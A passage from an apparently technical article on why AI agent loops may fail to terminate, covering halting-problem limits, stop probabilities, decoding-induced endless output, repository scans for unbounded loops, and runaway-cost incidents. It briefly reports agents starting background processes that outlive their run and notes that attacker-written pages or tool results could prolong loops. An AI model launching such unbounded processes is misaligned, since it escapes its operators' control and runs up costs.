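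| OOLONG | Codestral-22B | 48.2 | 45.6 | Well-written loops |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-235B | 58.6 | 54.2 | Free movement through the repository |
| CodeQA | Llama-70B | 46.4 | 43.8 | Division by file |
| CodeQA | Llama-405B | 62.1 | 55.7 | Several passes, with backtracking |
| CodeQA | Codestral-22B | 49.3 | 44.8 | Division by function |

Six of the seven involve models that the paper classes as strong, and four involve code repositories. The largest gap, 6.4 points, favored a model that read the code several times and backtracked. Rereading helps when one file changes the meaning of another, but the termination proof rules it out, because a program that returns to text it has already read is no longer working on something smaller. But the gaps are small. CodeQA had 23 questions, so one answer is worth about four points.

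According to the published algorithm, λ-RLM does not divide a text that fits in the context window. Five of the nine models have 128,000-token windows, and the inputs on three of the tasks ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so these models should have received most of those texts whole. It is therefore unclear how much of their improvement came from dividing the text.

The paper's worked example also unfairly compares λ-RLM, which answers a counting question over 131,000 tokens with 6 calls for $0.17, with an RLM run that cost $1.12 and failed. The failed run, in which Qwen3-Coder repeated its work five times, was on a different task, listing pairs of users. Zhang and colleagues report an RLM run that answered a similar counting question correctly for $0.38.

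The evidence for λ-RLM appears to come only from its own paper so far. Other researchers have tested RLMs, with mixed results. *$\pi^2$* (2026) ran the public RLM package on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, and measured 41.55 on OOLONG, compared with 33.31 for a version of the model fine-tuned on long texts. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) reports that a later variant scored 38% on a version of OOLONG where GPT-5-mini alone scored 14%, though the variant could use more computation.

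Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found that RLMs could hurt performance on easy tasks. On its own, DeepSeek v3.2 found the hidden phrase every time, in 3.6 seconds on average. As an RLM, it scored 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, where it took 344.5 seconds. On OOLONG, its score rose from 0% on its own to 42.1% at depth 1, then fell to 33.7% at depth 2. The 0% is misleading because the model had found answers in an early run but wrote them in the wrong format. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, and attributes part of the delay to models repeatedly rechecking answers they had already extracted.

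The updated results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect of recursion depth depends on the model. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 improved from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 to 32.0, which the researchers attribute to coding errors that spread through the sub-calls. In theory, a low cap on depth also limits which problems can be solved. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a constant depth is no more powerful than summarising within a single context, while deep recursion can solve a much larger class of problems.

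### Tasks that do not shrink

Many tasks people give to agents have no quantity that is sure to fall as the work proceeds. In debugging, the number of failing tests usually falls, but that is not enough to prove that the agent will stop. A repair can break tests that used to pass, and an agent may spend ten steps finding the cause of a bug while the number stays the same.

In open-ended search, by contrast, the work can grow. Each web page an agent reads may link to twenty more, so the list of unread pages can get longer as the agent reads. But if the agent searches a fixed collection of 1,000 documents and opens each at most once, the number of unread documents is a decreasing measure, and the search ends after at most 1,000 readings.

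A negotiation has no obvious size. Two agents can exchange offers indefinitely, and the gap between their prices may widen after a bad offer or keep narrowing without ever closing. A rule that every new offer must improve on the last by at least $1 would limit the number of offers, provided that the price also has a fixed limit. But someone has to impose that rule, just as someone has to choose a step limit.

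Often only part of a task shrinks as the agent works. A debugging agent may begin by reading each of 40 source files once and then try repairs until the tests pass. The file count limits the reading to 40 files, but someone still has to choose a limit for the repairs.

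## What can be promised when the model decides to stop?

When a task has no built-in limit and nobody has set one, only the model's output can end the run. No general method can then determine in advance whether a run will end. A proof can still show that a run ends with a given probability if the model's chance of stopping stays high enough, and tests can estimate how often runs fail to end.

### A question with no general answer

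Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a program that checks the even numbers from 4 up and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The agent writes the program, runs it and waits for the result. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program never stops and the agent's run never ends, so anyone who could predict whether the run ends would settle the conjecture. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same search to show that a gatekeeper cannot clear every safe program by reading its code.

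Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose such a procedure, D, existed. Then someone could write a program G that takes a program's code as input, uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite. G loops forever if D outputs yes and halts if D outputs no. When G runs on its own code, D's output is wrong either way, so D cannot exist. If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that, but running it for any finite time cannot confirm that it never will.

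A language model that reads a limited amount of text is too simple to raise this problem by itself. Schuurmans notes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that a deterministic model of this kind is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans then connected a model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory and wrote prompts that made the combined system simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The surrounding code is a `while True` loop that ends when the next instruction in memory is "halt", and the model's output puts that instruction there. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves a similar result without external memory, for a model that can write an unlimited chain of thought.

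Coding agents don't need such constructions, because they can run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that an agent inherits the halting problem of its tools. They describe an agent that runs a program and, if it returns, requests a dangerous one. Deciding whether this agent is safe means deciding whether the first program halts. Without the dangerous request, the agent halts if and only if the program does, so its termination is also undecidable. Random sampling doesn't change this, since a sampled agent is equivalent to a deterministic one that receives its random bits as extra input.

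Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to what programs compute. If a property depends only on a program's input and output, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which turns a halting question into a question about the property. For example, the question of whether program M halts on input w can be turned into a question about a new program that first runs M on w and then sorts a list. The new program sorts lists if and only if M halts on w, so a procedure that could decide whether any given program sorts lists would solve the halting problem.

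Rice's theorem therefore also limits completion guarantees, because no checker can confirm, for every program an agent might write, that the program does what the user asked. However, Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral.

### What changes when the system is finite

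Undecidability means that no single method can determine whether a program ends for all programs, but it is still possible to tell for some. The ten-step loop shown earlier plainly ends, and software tools can prove termination for many less obvious programs. These tools are approximate, however, and sometimes can neither prove nor disprove termination (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*).

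It is decidable whether a model will end a particular run within a fixed limit, such as 20 steps, because one can run it for that long and check. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must use essentially the whole time budget on at least one program. But simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases are adversarial rather than typical.

Real agents are also finite in other ways. Franco and Gershenson consider a deterministic agent whose tools always return and whose context keeps a fixed number of recent entries, each of limited size. This agent has finitely many possible contexts, so every run either stops or repeats an earlier context and then loops forever. Simulating the run until it stops or a context repeats therefore decides whether it ends.

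The simulation could take too long to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 128,000 tokens, there are 10^640,000 possible full contexts. Franco and Gershenson show that the matching safety question is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving it.

Nobody can work out from a model's billions of weights how it will respond to every context it might receive. For an agent on real hardware, this, rather than undecidability, is the obstacle to promising that the agent will stop.

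### A floor under the stop probability

Models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same context can produce a tool call in one run and a closing message in another. The **stop probability** is the chance that the model ends the run at a given step, if the run has not already ended.

Suppose that at every step the model's probability of stopping is at least some positive number p, whatever has happened in the run so far. The chance that the run continues past step n is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the run ends with probability 1. The steps don't have to be independent, because the lower bound holds after every possible history.

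The floor also limits the average length. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) defines expected running time as the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the run lasts more than n steps. (A run of three steps adds to this sum three times, at n = 0, 1 and 2.) The expected length is therefore at most

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

With p = 0.1, a run takes at most 10 steps on average, and at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of runs pass 50 steps. Smaller floors give much weaker guarantees:

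| Floor p | Average length is at most | At most 1% of runs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 44 steps |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 90 steps |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 459 steps |

Unlike a step limit, a floor on the probability of stopping at each step does not guarantee that a run will end within any fixed number of steps. It can also end long tasks too early, because it applies from the first step. An agent can complete a 20-step task only if it does not stop at any of the first 19 steps. With a floor of 0.1, the chance of that is at most 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. A floor of 0.001 raises this maximum to 98%, but the average run could then be as long as 1,000 steps. A step limit of 50 would not affect the 20-step task.

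Ideally, an agent's stop probability would be close to 0 until the work was done and close to 1 afterwards. Such a probability has no useful lower bound over the whole run.

Another approach is to assume a minimum probability of progress at each step. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) considers a whole number that starts no higher than B, never rises, and has a probability of at least ε of being lowered by the agent at each step. Each reduction takes at most 1/ε steps on average, so the number reaches zero after at most B/ε steps on average. An agent with 40 files to read, and at least a 25% chance of reading a new one at each step, would need at most 160 steps on average. The argument does not apply to debugging, which has no such number. The paper gives no general bound for agents built on language models.

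### When the stop probability falls

It is not enough for the stop probability to stay above zero, because it can shrink as the run goes on.

Suppose that it is 1/(k + 1) at step k, so that it starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance that the run continues past step n is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

The chance that the run is still going shrinks to zero, so the run ends with probability 1. But its expected length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. If a developer averaged more and more runs, the average would drift upwards because of occasional enormous runs. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the average would be only about 7.5 steps.

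If the stop probability is instead 1/(k + 1)², it starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of continuing past step n is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

which approaches 1/2. Half of all runs never end, even though every one of them could have stopped at any step.

| Steps | Still running, stop probability 0.1 | Still running, 1/(k + 1) | Still running, 1/(k + 1)² |
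|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) proves the general rule for the tokens of a text, and the rule applies equally to the steps of a run. Let sₜ be the probability of stopping at step t, averaged over the runs that have reached that step. The process ends with probability 1 if and only if some sₜ equals 1 or the sum of all the sₜ is infinite.

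- If the sum is infinite, use the fact that 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ. The chance of continuing past step n is then at most e to the power of −(s₁ + … + sₙ), which shrinks to zero.
- If the sum is finite and no stop probability equals 1, then from some step onwards the remaining ones add up to less than 1/2. A run that reaches this step has less than an even chance of ever stopping. Some runs do reach it, because only finitely many steps come before it and each leaves some chance of continuing.

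The average stop probability among unfinished runs can fall because some runs get stuck. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model that has just written the letter a writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2, and ends the text with probability 0.1. After a b, it can only write more b's. For an agent, ending the text corresponds to finishing, and writing b corresponds to entering a state it cannot leave. Only a third of runs ever end. By step 11, the average has dropped from 10% to 0.4%, since nearly all the unfinished runs are stuck. If the model also had a 10% chance of ending the text after each b, every run would end with probability 1.

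*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) shows that deciding whether a probabilistic program ends with probability 1 is Π⁰₂-complete, which makes it harder than the halting problem. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not decide this for every probabilistic program.

### Text that never ends

A model finishes a reply by producing a special symbol called an end token. If it never produced one, the model call would never return, which would violate the premise of Liu's termination theorem.

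Du and colleagues prove that any Transformer with a fixed number of layers, the design behind most current language models, produces finite text with probability 1. The internal values of such a network stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes. Softmax, the function that turns these values into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. The probability of the end token therefore never falls below some fixed positive value. The proof does not cover models that can give a token a probability of exactly zero.

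Under ideal conditions, the argument extends to a whole agent run. A limited window allows only finitely many contexts, and after each one the model has some chance of replying "Done" without requesting a tool. The smallest of these finitely many positive probabilities is still positive, so the run ends with probability 1 if the tools always return. But that minimum could be 10⁻³⁰, in which case the expected length could be as high as 10³⁰ steps. Real hardware may also round such a small probability to zero.

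In practice, moreover, programs often don't sample from the model's full distribution. A decoding method is the rule that turns the probabilities into text, and several common methods discard unlikely tokens:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.
- Top-k sampling chooses among the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling chooses from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold.
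- Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones.

*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that greedy search, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling can all produce endless text from a model that always stops under full sampling. The proof uses a model in which the end token always has some probability but always ranks last. Full sampling eventually picks that token, but a method that discards the lowest-ranked token never can.

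The two-letter model shows the same effect. In the version that always ends, there is a 10% chance of stopping after either letter. Greedy decoding writes *a* forever, because another *a* is always the most likely choice. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 80% keeps only *a* and *b* after an *a*, and only *b* after a *b*, so it never chooses the end token either. The 10% minimum applies when sampling from the full distribution, and both decoding methods reduce it to zero.

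Welleck and colleagues tested whether this happens with trained models by giving two types of small recurrent network the openings of Wikipedia sentences and counting how many continuations reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. None did with full sampling. With greedy decoding, about 12% did for the simpler type of network and 1.5% for the other. For the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early Transformer model, 37.91% of greedy continuations reached a 500-token limit.

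Welleck and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a decoding method that always keeps the end token among its candidates, which preserves the floor on that token's probability. The other is a different output layer that makes the end token's probability rise with every token. The new layer cut GPT-2's rate of non-terminating outputs from 37.91% to zero, but raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.92 to 27.25. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) relaxes this design by letting the end token's probability fall as well as rise, as long as it eventually approaches 1.

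### Repetition in reasoning models

Looping became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

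All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, the setting that makes a model favor its most probable tokens. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger "teacher" model whose output it had learned from. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on harder problems, with 51% on the hardest and 13% on the easiest.

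Pipis and colleagues trace part of the problem to imperfect learning. Suppose the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7 and goes back with probability 0.3. If the student cannot tell the right way forward from four wrong ones, it splits the 0.7 evenly among all five, giving each 0.14. Going back still has probability 0.3, which makes it the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

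Raising the temperature largely removes the loops, but it does not correct what the student failed to learn, and the student's responses remain longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. They also find that the longer a model repeats itself, the more probability it assigns to continuing the repetition. Its chance of escaping a loop can then fall over time, so a positive probability of stopping at each step may not be enough to guarantee that it stops.

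These figures come from open models available in 2025, and newer models may loop less. But *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed ones. Some repeated numbers and others repeated statements, and repeated statements were much more common in reasoning models than in other language models. The paper also proposes a way to predict these loops from a model's internal values.

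### Networks that learn when to halt

Researchers were training neural networks to decide when to stop well before anyone built agents on language models. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves added a halting unit, whose output helps determine whether the network keeps computing before it answers. According to *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016), the network adds up these outputs, each between 0 and 1, and stops when the total reaches 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant.

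With ε = 0.01, the network would stop at its third step if the values were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. It would never stop if they were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, because their total never exceeds 0.65. So the rule guarantees termination only if something prevents the values from shrinking too fast.

Later designs added a hard cap:

- *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) sets the halting value of the last unit to 1, which forces the network to stop there.
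- *Reasoning with Memory Augmented Neural Networks for Language Comprehension* (2016) makes the model answer at step T if it has not stopped earlier.
- *PonderNet* (2021) trains the network towards a constant stop probability λ, which would give an average of 1/λ steps, and cuts the distribution off at N steps in training. The value λ is a target, not a floor.
- *Learning to Ponder* (2025) lets a language model refine its internal state until it is confident enough or the computing budget runs out.

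### What tests can add

If nobody can prove a floor, a developer can still run the agent many times and count the runs that fail to stop. Suppose that 300 test runs all end. If the true rate of endless runs were q, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when q is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation, accurate for large numbers of runs, is 3 divided by the number of runs:

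| Test runs, all of which ended | Upper 95% bound on the rate of endless runs |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all 300 runs in a test stop, the rate of endless runs could still be just below 1%. A service that starts 10,000 runs a day would then have nearly 100 endless runs daily.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the runs in actual use. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks can provide less evidence than one run on each of 300 tasks. If the task alone determined whether the agent got stuck, the repeated runs would provide only 30 independent results, and the bound would be 9.5%. The result applies only to the model, mix of tasks and prompt in the test, so a new model version or a reworded prompt requires a new test. An attacker who controls what a tool returns may also produce contexts that no test included. A clean test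 also does not show that the agent finished the work.

Every test has a cutoff, so it can't show that a run would never end. A run still going after 50 steps may be about to finish. Good results on short runs may also be little evidence of how long runs behave. If the stop probability were 0.1 at every step, only one or two of 300 runs would pass step 50, so the test would provide almost no evidence about the stop probability at step 60.

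A statistical model can fill this gap if another assumption holds. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to records of agent runs, which assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Some states stand for stages of the work, and two final states stand for success and failure. If a final state can be reached from every other state, the fitted chain ends with probability 1, and the developer can calculate how likely it is to end in success. The method includes tests of whether the records support the Markov assumption. The loops that Pipis and colleagues describe would probably violate it unless the states recorded how long a repetition had lasted, because a model on its twentieth repetition is less likely to stop repeating than one on its second.

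## Why do agents with available limits still run without end?

Most agent frameworks let developers cap a loop, usually with a single line that sets `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, or `max_iter` in CrewAI. Yet published agent programs contain loops with no limit. Some developers leave the setting out. Others write their own loop around the framework's calls, where the framework's cap doesn't apply, or cap one part of a path and let the rest repeat freely.

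The largest study of the problem is the scan of 6,549 repositories by Hou and colleagues, which found the bisheng loop.

### Infinite agentic loops

Hou and colleagues call such a loop an **infinite agentic loop**. Code counts as one if it meets three conditions:

- It contains a feedback path, meaning that the result of a model call, a tool or another agent can send execution back to an earlier point.
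- The path leads to something costly, such as a model call, or to something that makes stored data grow, such as adding to the message history.
- No effective bound covers the path.

The name is slightly misleading, because a loop can meet all three conditions and still end promptly every time it runs. It counts as a failure because nothing in the program guarantees that it will end.

An exit that depends on the model's output, like the one in the bisheng loop, does not count as a bound. That loop may end after one or two searches in an ordinary conversation, but a confusing result or a page written by an attacker could prompt many more. The same problem arises when the exit depends on a tool's result, an error or an outside service. For example, a loop that waits for a remote job to finish will never exit if the job hangs.

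### From source code to cycles

The scanner, IAL-Scan, reads a program's code without running it. It works in four stages:

1. **Extract facts.** The scanner parses the Python files and records loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits. It also needs to know how each framework behaves. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a cycle by listing connections between steps, without writing `while` anywhere.
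2. **Build a graph.** Loops, costly calls and updates to growing data become nodes. Edges show how execution can pass from one node to another.
3. **Find cycles.** The scanner looks for groups of nodes in which a path leads from every node to every other. It ignores exits at this stage because it only needs to know what can repeat. It then drops cycles that the agent can never reach, along with common harmless ones, such as code that fetches a list page by page.
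4. **Check the bounds.** For each remaining cycle, the scanner works out what decides whether to continue and whether a limit covers the repeating path. It has separate labels for limits that are missing, weak, disabled, ineffective or bypassed.

In the bisheng graph, the `while` loop, the model call and the line that extends the message history form a cycle. The model controls the only exit and no limit covers the cycle, so the scanner keeps it as a candidate.

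A language model, GPT-5.5, then examines the code around each candidate and discards those that appear harmless. Two researchers independently read the remaining reports and decide which are real.

### What the scan found

The corpus contained 33.4 million lines of Python. Every repository had at least one GitHub star and held an application built with one of eight frameworks, rather than a tutorial or an isolated example. The four stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of the reports (91.9%) as failures, across 47 projects.

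| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflows that loop back without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| One agent running, delegating to or evaluating another | 5 | 4 |

In a conversation between agents, each message prompts a reply. AutoGen, the framework behind 22 of the 68 failures, lets developers set a maximum number of turns and write a test that recognises a closing message. If developers write only the test, the conversation ends only when an agent sends a message that the test recognises. Two agents that keep thanking each other could continue long after finishing the work.

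### A retry loop

One of the confirmed failures is in a project called LiteRAG, where the program asks a model for a plan until it gets one it can use. In outline, with simplified names, the code does this:

```
success = false
while not success:
    while not success:
        reply = ask_model(prompt)
        try:
            plan = parse(reply)
            success = true
        except ParseError:
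            pass
    if not acceptable(plan):
        success = false
```

The inner loop repeats until the program can parse the model's reply, and the outer loop repeats until the plan is also acceptable. The program silently discards parsing errors, so a model that keeps producing malformed plans causes repeated paid calls with no visible error. If the prompt stays the same and the model uses greedy decoding, a reply that fails once is likely to fail again.

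A developer could bound both loops by merging them:

```
for attempt in range(5):
    reply = ask_model(prompt, timeout=60)
    try:
        plan = parse(reply)
    except ParseError:
        continue
    if acceptable(plan):
        return plan
raise PlanningFailed("no usable plan in 5 attempts")
```

Malformed and rejected plans now both count toward the same limit of five attempts. The time-out prevents any single call from hanging, so the model calls take at most five minutes in total. The last line signals to the caller that planning failed.

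Adding a counter only to the original inner loop would not have been enough. Suppose the model always writes well-formed plans and the program always rejects them. The inner loop would succeed on its first attempt every time, so its counter would never pass 1, while the outer loop continued forever.

### A tool-call loop

The second case comes from ai-virtual-assistant, a project in NVIDIA's collection of AI blueprints. The program gives the model a set of tools and asks for a reply. If the reply contains neither a tool request nor any text, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and tries again:

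```
while true:
    result = ask_model(messages, tools)
    if result.tool_calls is empty and result.text is empty:
        messages.add("Respond with a real output.")
    else:
        break
return result
```

This loop is less likely to run for long than the one in LiteRAG, because any text or tool request ends it. But if a fault at the provider made every reply empty, the program would keep calling the model and the message history would keep growing. Three attempts should be enough to get past an occasional empty reply:

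```
for attempt in range(3):
    result = ask_model(messages, tools, timeout=60)
    if result.tool_calls is not empty or result.text is not empty:
        return result
    messages.add("Respond with a real output.")
raise EmptyReply("3 empty replies in a row")
```

The new counter counts only empty replies. When the model requests a tool, this function returns, the surrounding program runs the tool, and the next call restarts the count at zero, so the agent loop still needs its own limit. With a limit of 20 steps and up to three attempts per step, a run could make at most 60 model calls.

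A step limit alone would not have fixed the original function, because all its retries happen within one step.

### A limit on the wrong loop

Misplaced limits are easy to miss in a code review because the code does contain a limit. In this example, an agent writes a draft and a second model evaluates it:

```
approved = false
while not approved:
    draft = run_agent(writer, feedback, max_turns=10)
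    approved, feedback = evaluate(draft)
```

The writer can take at most ten turns per draft, but the evaluator can ask for any number of drafts. Each new draft resets the turn count, so 50 drafts could take 500 turns. Hou and colleagues therefore do not accept an inner cap like this as a bound on the outer cycle. A limit of four drafts would bound the outer cycle, allowing at most 40 writer turns and four evaluations.

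A limit can also fail because the program doesn't check it often enough. Khan's catalogue of budget overruns includes an issue from Mastra, another agent framework, in which the TokenLimiter component did not run on every pass through the loop.

A step limit may not control spending even when it covers the right loop. Khan gave a retry task a budget of two cents and ran it in LangGraph with a limit of 20 steps, in CrewAI with 5 iterations and in AutoGen with 4 turns. All three exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. The model ran at temperature 0, which made the runs almost identical, so they are closer to one observation per framework than to 30.

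Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide default budgets, apply them to the whole feedback path, and warn developers about cycles that no limit covers. At present a developer who combines two agents has to work out which limits still apply.

### How much the scan can establish

The 47 affected projects make up 0.7% of the corpus. The share may be so small partly because the scanner accepts a framework's default limit as a bound, so a loop can count as bounded even if its developer never thought about stopping.

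The true share could be higher, because nobody knows how many failures the scanner missed. Hou and colleagues looked for missed cases by running two other methods, a coding agent and a language model that read files one at a time, and reviewing the alerts that only those methods raised. They found seven more failures. But they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate, not on the other 6,285.

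The language model that filters the candidates is another source of uncertainty. Without it, the scanner would report all 340 candidates, only 20% of which are confirmed failures. The paper counts the other 272 as false positives, apparently including 266 that only the language model had rejected. If some of those rejections were wrong, the true number of failures is higher.

The filter's decisions also vary between runs and between models. When the researchers ran the scan three times, it reported 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With three other models in place of GPT-5.5, it reported between 41 and 54. The variation makes it uncertain how many failures another scan would find, but it doesn't affect the 68 already found, because the researchers confirmed each of them by reading the code.

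The scan also covers only public Python projects built with eight frameworks, so it provides little evidence about private code, other languages or agents built without a framework. It excludes lack of progress that is not visible in the source code. For example, it would not count an agent that rereads the same file until it reaches a limit of 500 steps, because the loop has a bound, even though the run may waste a great deal of money.

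Hou and colleagues list "missing strong bound" as a root cause of all 68 failures. This is true by definition, because the reviewers confirmed a failure only if no strong bound covered the path. The other root causes are more informative, and a failure can have more than one. Tool-controlled retries contributed to 28 failures, model-controlled stopping to 26, and a missing exit to 23.

The six false positives show why checking for limits is difficult. Each loop had an effective bound that the scanner did not detect. For example, two workflows kept their counters outside the loop body, and another program relied on a default of three iterations.

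### Limits outside the configuration file

In Liu's survey of 835 agent configurations from GitHub, a checking program derived from the calculus λ_A flagged 94.1% as "structurally incomplete", meaning that the file alone did not define a complete agent in the calculus. Many files lacked something unrelated to stopping, such as the instructions for the model (282 files) or the model's name (51), so the 94.1% does not measure how many agents loop endlessly or even how many lack limits.

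The checker also flagged 483 files because they had no `terminate` tool. Liu then looked for other ways in which these agents could stop:

| How the agent can stop without a `terminate` tool | Files |
|---|---|
| The framework's own code handles stopping | 300 |
| The file sets a cap on iterations | 95 |
| The checker found no other mechanism | 88 |

Only the last group, about one file in ten, appears to be at risk of looping indefinitely. The 95 agents with a cap will stop, though the cap may cut them off before they finish. Frameworks that handle stopping do not always use a structural condition. AutoGen, for instance, may search the model's output for a closing phrase.

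Liu checked 50 of the original errors against the rest of their repositories and confirmed 27, a precision of 54%. The other 23 were false alarms because Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing setting. Findings about the step limit were somewhat more accurate, with 10 of 14 confirmed.

Liu describes the sample as a random sample of errors, but the full survey lists only one error about the step limit, so the 14 in the sample probably include warnings. With a sample of 50, the true precision could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%.

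Reading the Python code along with the configuration file removed almost all the false alarms. Precision rose to 96% in the sample of 50 and to 100% in a larger sample of 175. But 75 of the 175 were CrewAI configurations that Liu judged from general knowledge of the framework, not by inspecting each project, so the 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

If a configuration file has no `maxSteps`, a developer has reason to check whether the code sets the limit. Even `maxSteps: 20` doesn't prove that the agent is effectively bounded, because the code may call it inside another loop.

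### What runaway loops have cost

Users' reports show that some of these loops do run without end, but neither survey measures how often. Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's catalogue, with 27 of the 110 entries (a total that includes feature requests and other supplementary material) across 12 frameworks. Retries were also the most common pattern in the repository scan, which used a different method. This agreement is only suggestive, because two people who sorted Khan's entries by mechanism often disagreed.

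Only 12 of the 110 entries involve a framework with no working overall budget. Khan also found no case in which a fix arrived before a user had paid for an overrun. This is unsurprising because the catalogue is built from reports of overruns, and developers who fix a loop before it costs anything have little reason to report it.

One Claude Code user reported spending $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the process that shortens a long conversation to fit in the context window. The developers fixed that bug within two days, but a later report of a similar bug cited at least ten similar issues filed between August and December 2025. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, reported by a single user.

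A story circulating online describes a much larger bill of $47,000, which built up over 264 hours as one agent kept asking another for further analysis. PolicyLayer includes the story in a database of attacks but notes that the posts describing it appear to share an original author. Without an invoice or a named company, the amount is hard to verify.

Some runaway loops are in programs that an agent has written. *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a June 2026 incident in which Google AI Studio's Build agent generated an application that retried calls to a paid model without limit when errors occurred. The post is one customer's account of the cause and gives a support case number but no amount. A step limit on the Build agent would not have prevented the charges, because they came from running the application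 it had produced.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents readily started background processes with no stopping condition in response to harmless requests. Such a process can continue after the agent's run ends, so it needs a separate time-out or spending limit.

A monthly cap on the whole account covers more code but may act too late. Microsoft points out that a monthly cap takes effect only after the provider has added up the spending, by which time the run that overspent has already finished. To interrupt that run, the program has to check a per-run budget while the run is in progress.

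## How is a limit chosen, and what happens when a run reaches it?

A per-run limit that is too low cuts off runs that would have succeeded, while one that is too high wastes many steps on runs that never will. The right limit depends on how long successful runs take, how many tasks the agent can never finish, what a step costs and what a completed task is worth.

### The price of one more completed task

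Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks and would never finish 200 of them, however long it ran. Of the other 800, it finishes 720 by step 60 and 792 by step 200. Each step costs $0.02.

With a limit of 60, 280 runs are still going when the limit ends them. Raising the limit to 200 gives each of these runs up to 140 more steps, so the extra cost is at most

280 × 140 × $0.02 = $784

and the agent completes 72 more tasks, at about $10.90 each. The true figure is somewhat lower, because those 72 runs stop when they finish. Even if they all finished at step 61, though, each would cost about $8.11. Most of the money, $560, goes on the 200 hopeless tasks.

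The share of hopeless tasks therefore matters a great deal. In this table the agent always finishes 90% of the feasible tasks by step 60 and 99% by step 200:

| Hopeless tasks per 1,000 | Extra completions | Extra cost, at most | Cost per extra completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | $280 | $3.11 |
| 100 | 81 | $532 | $6.57 |
| 200 | 72 | $784 | $10.89 |
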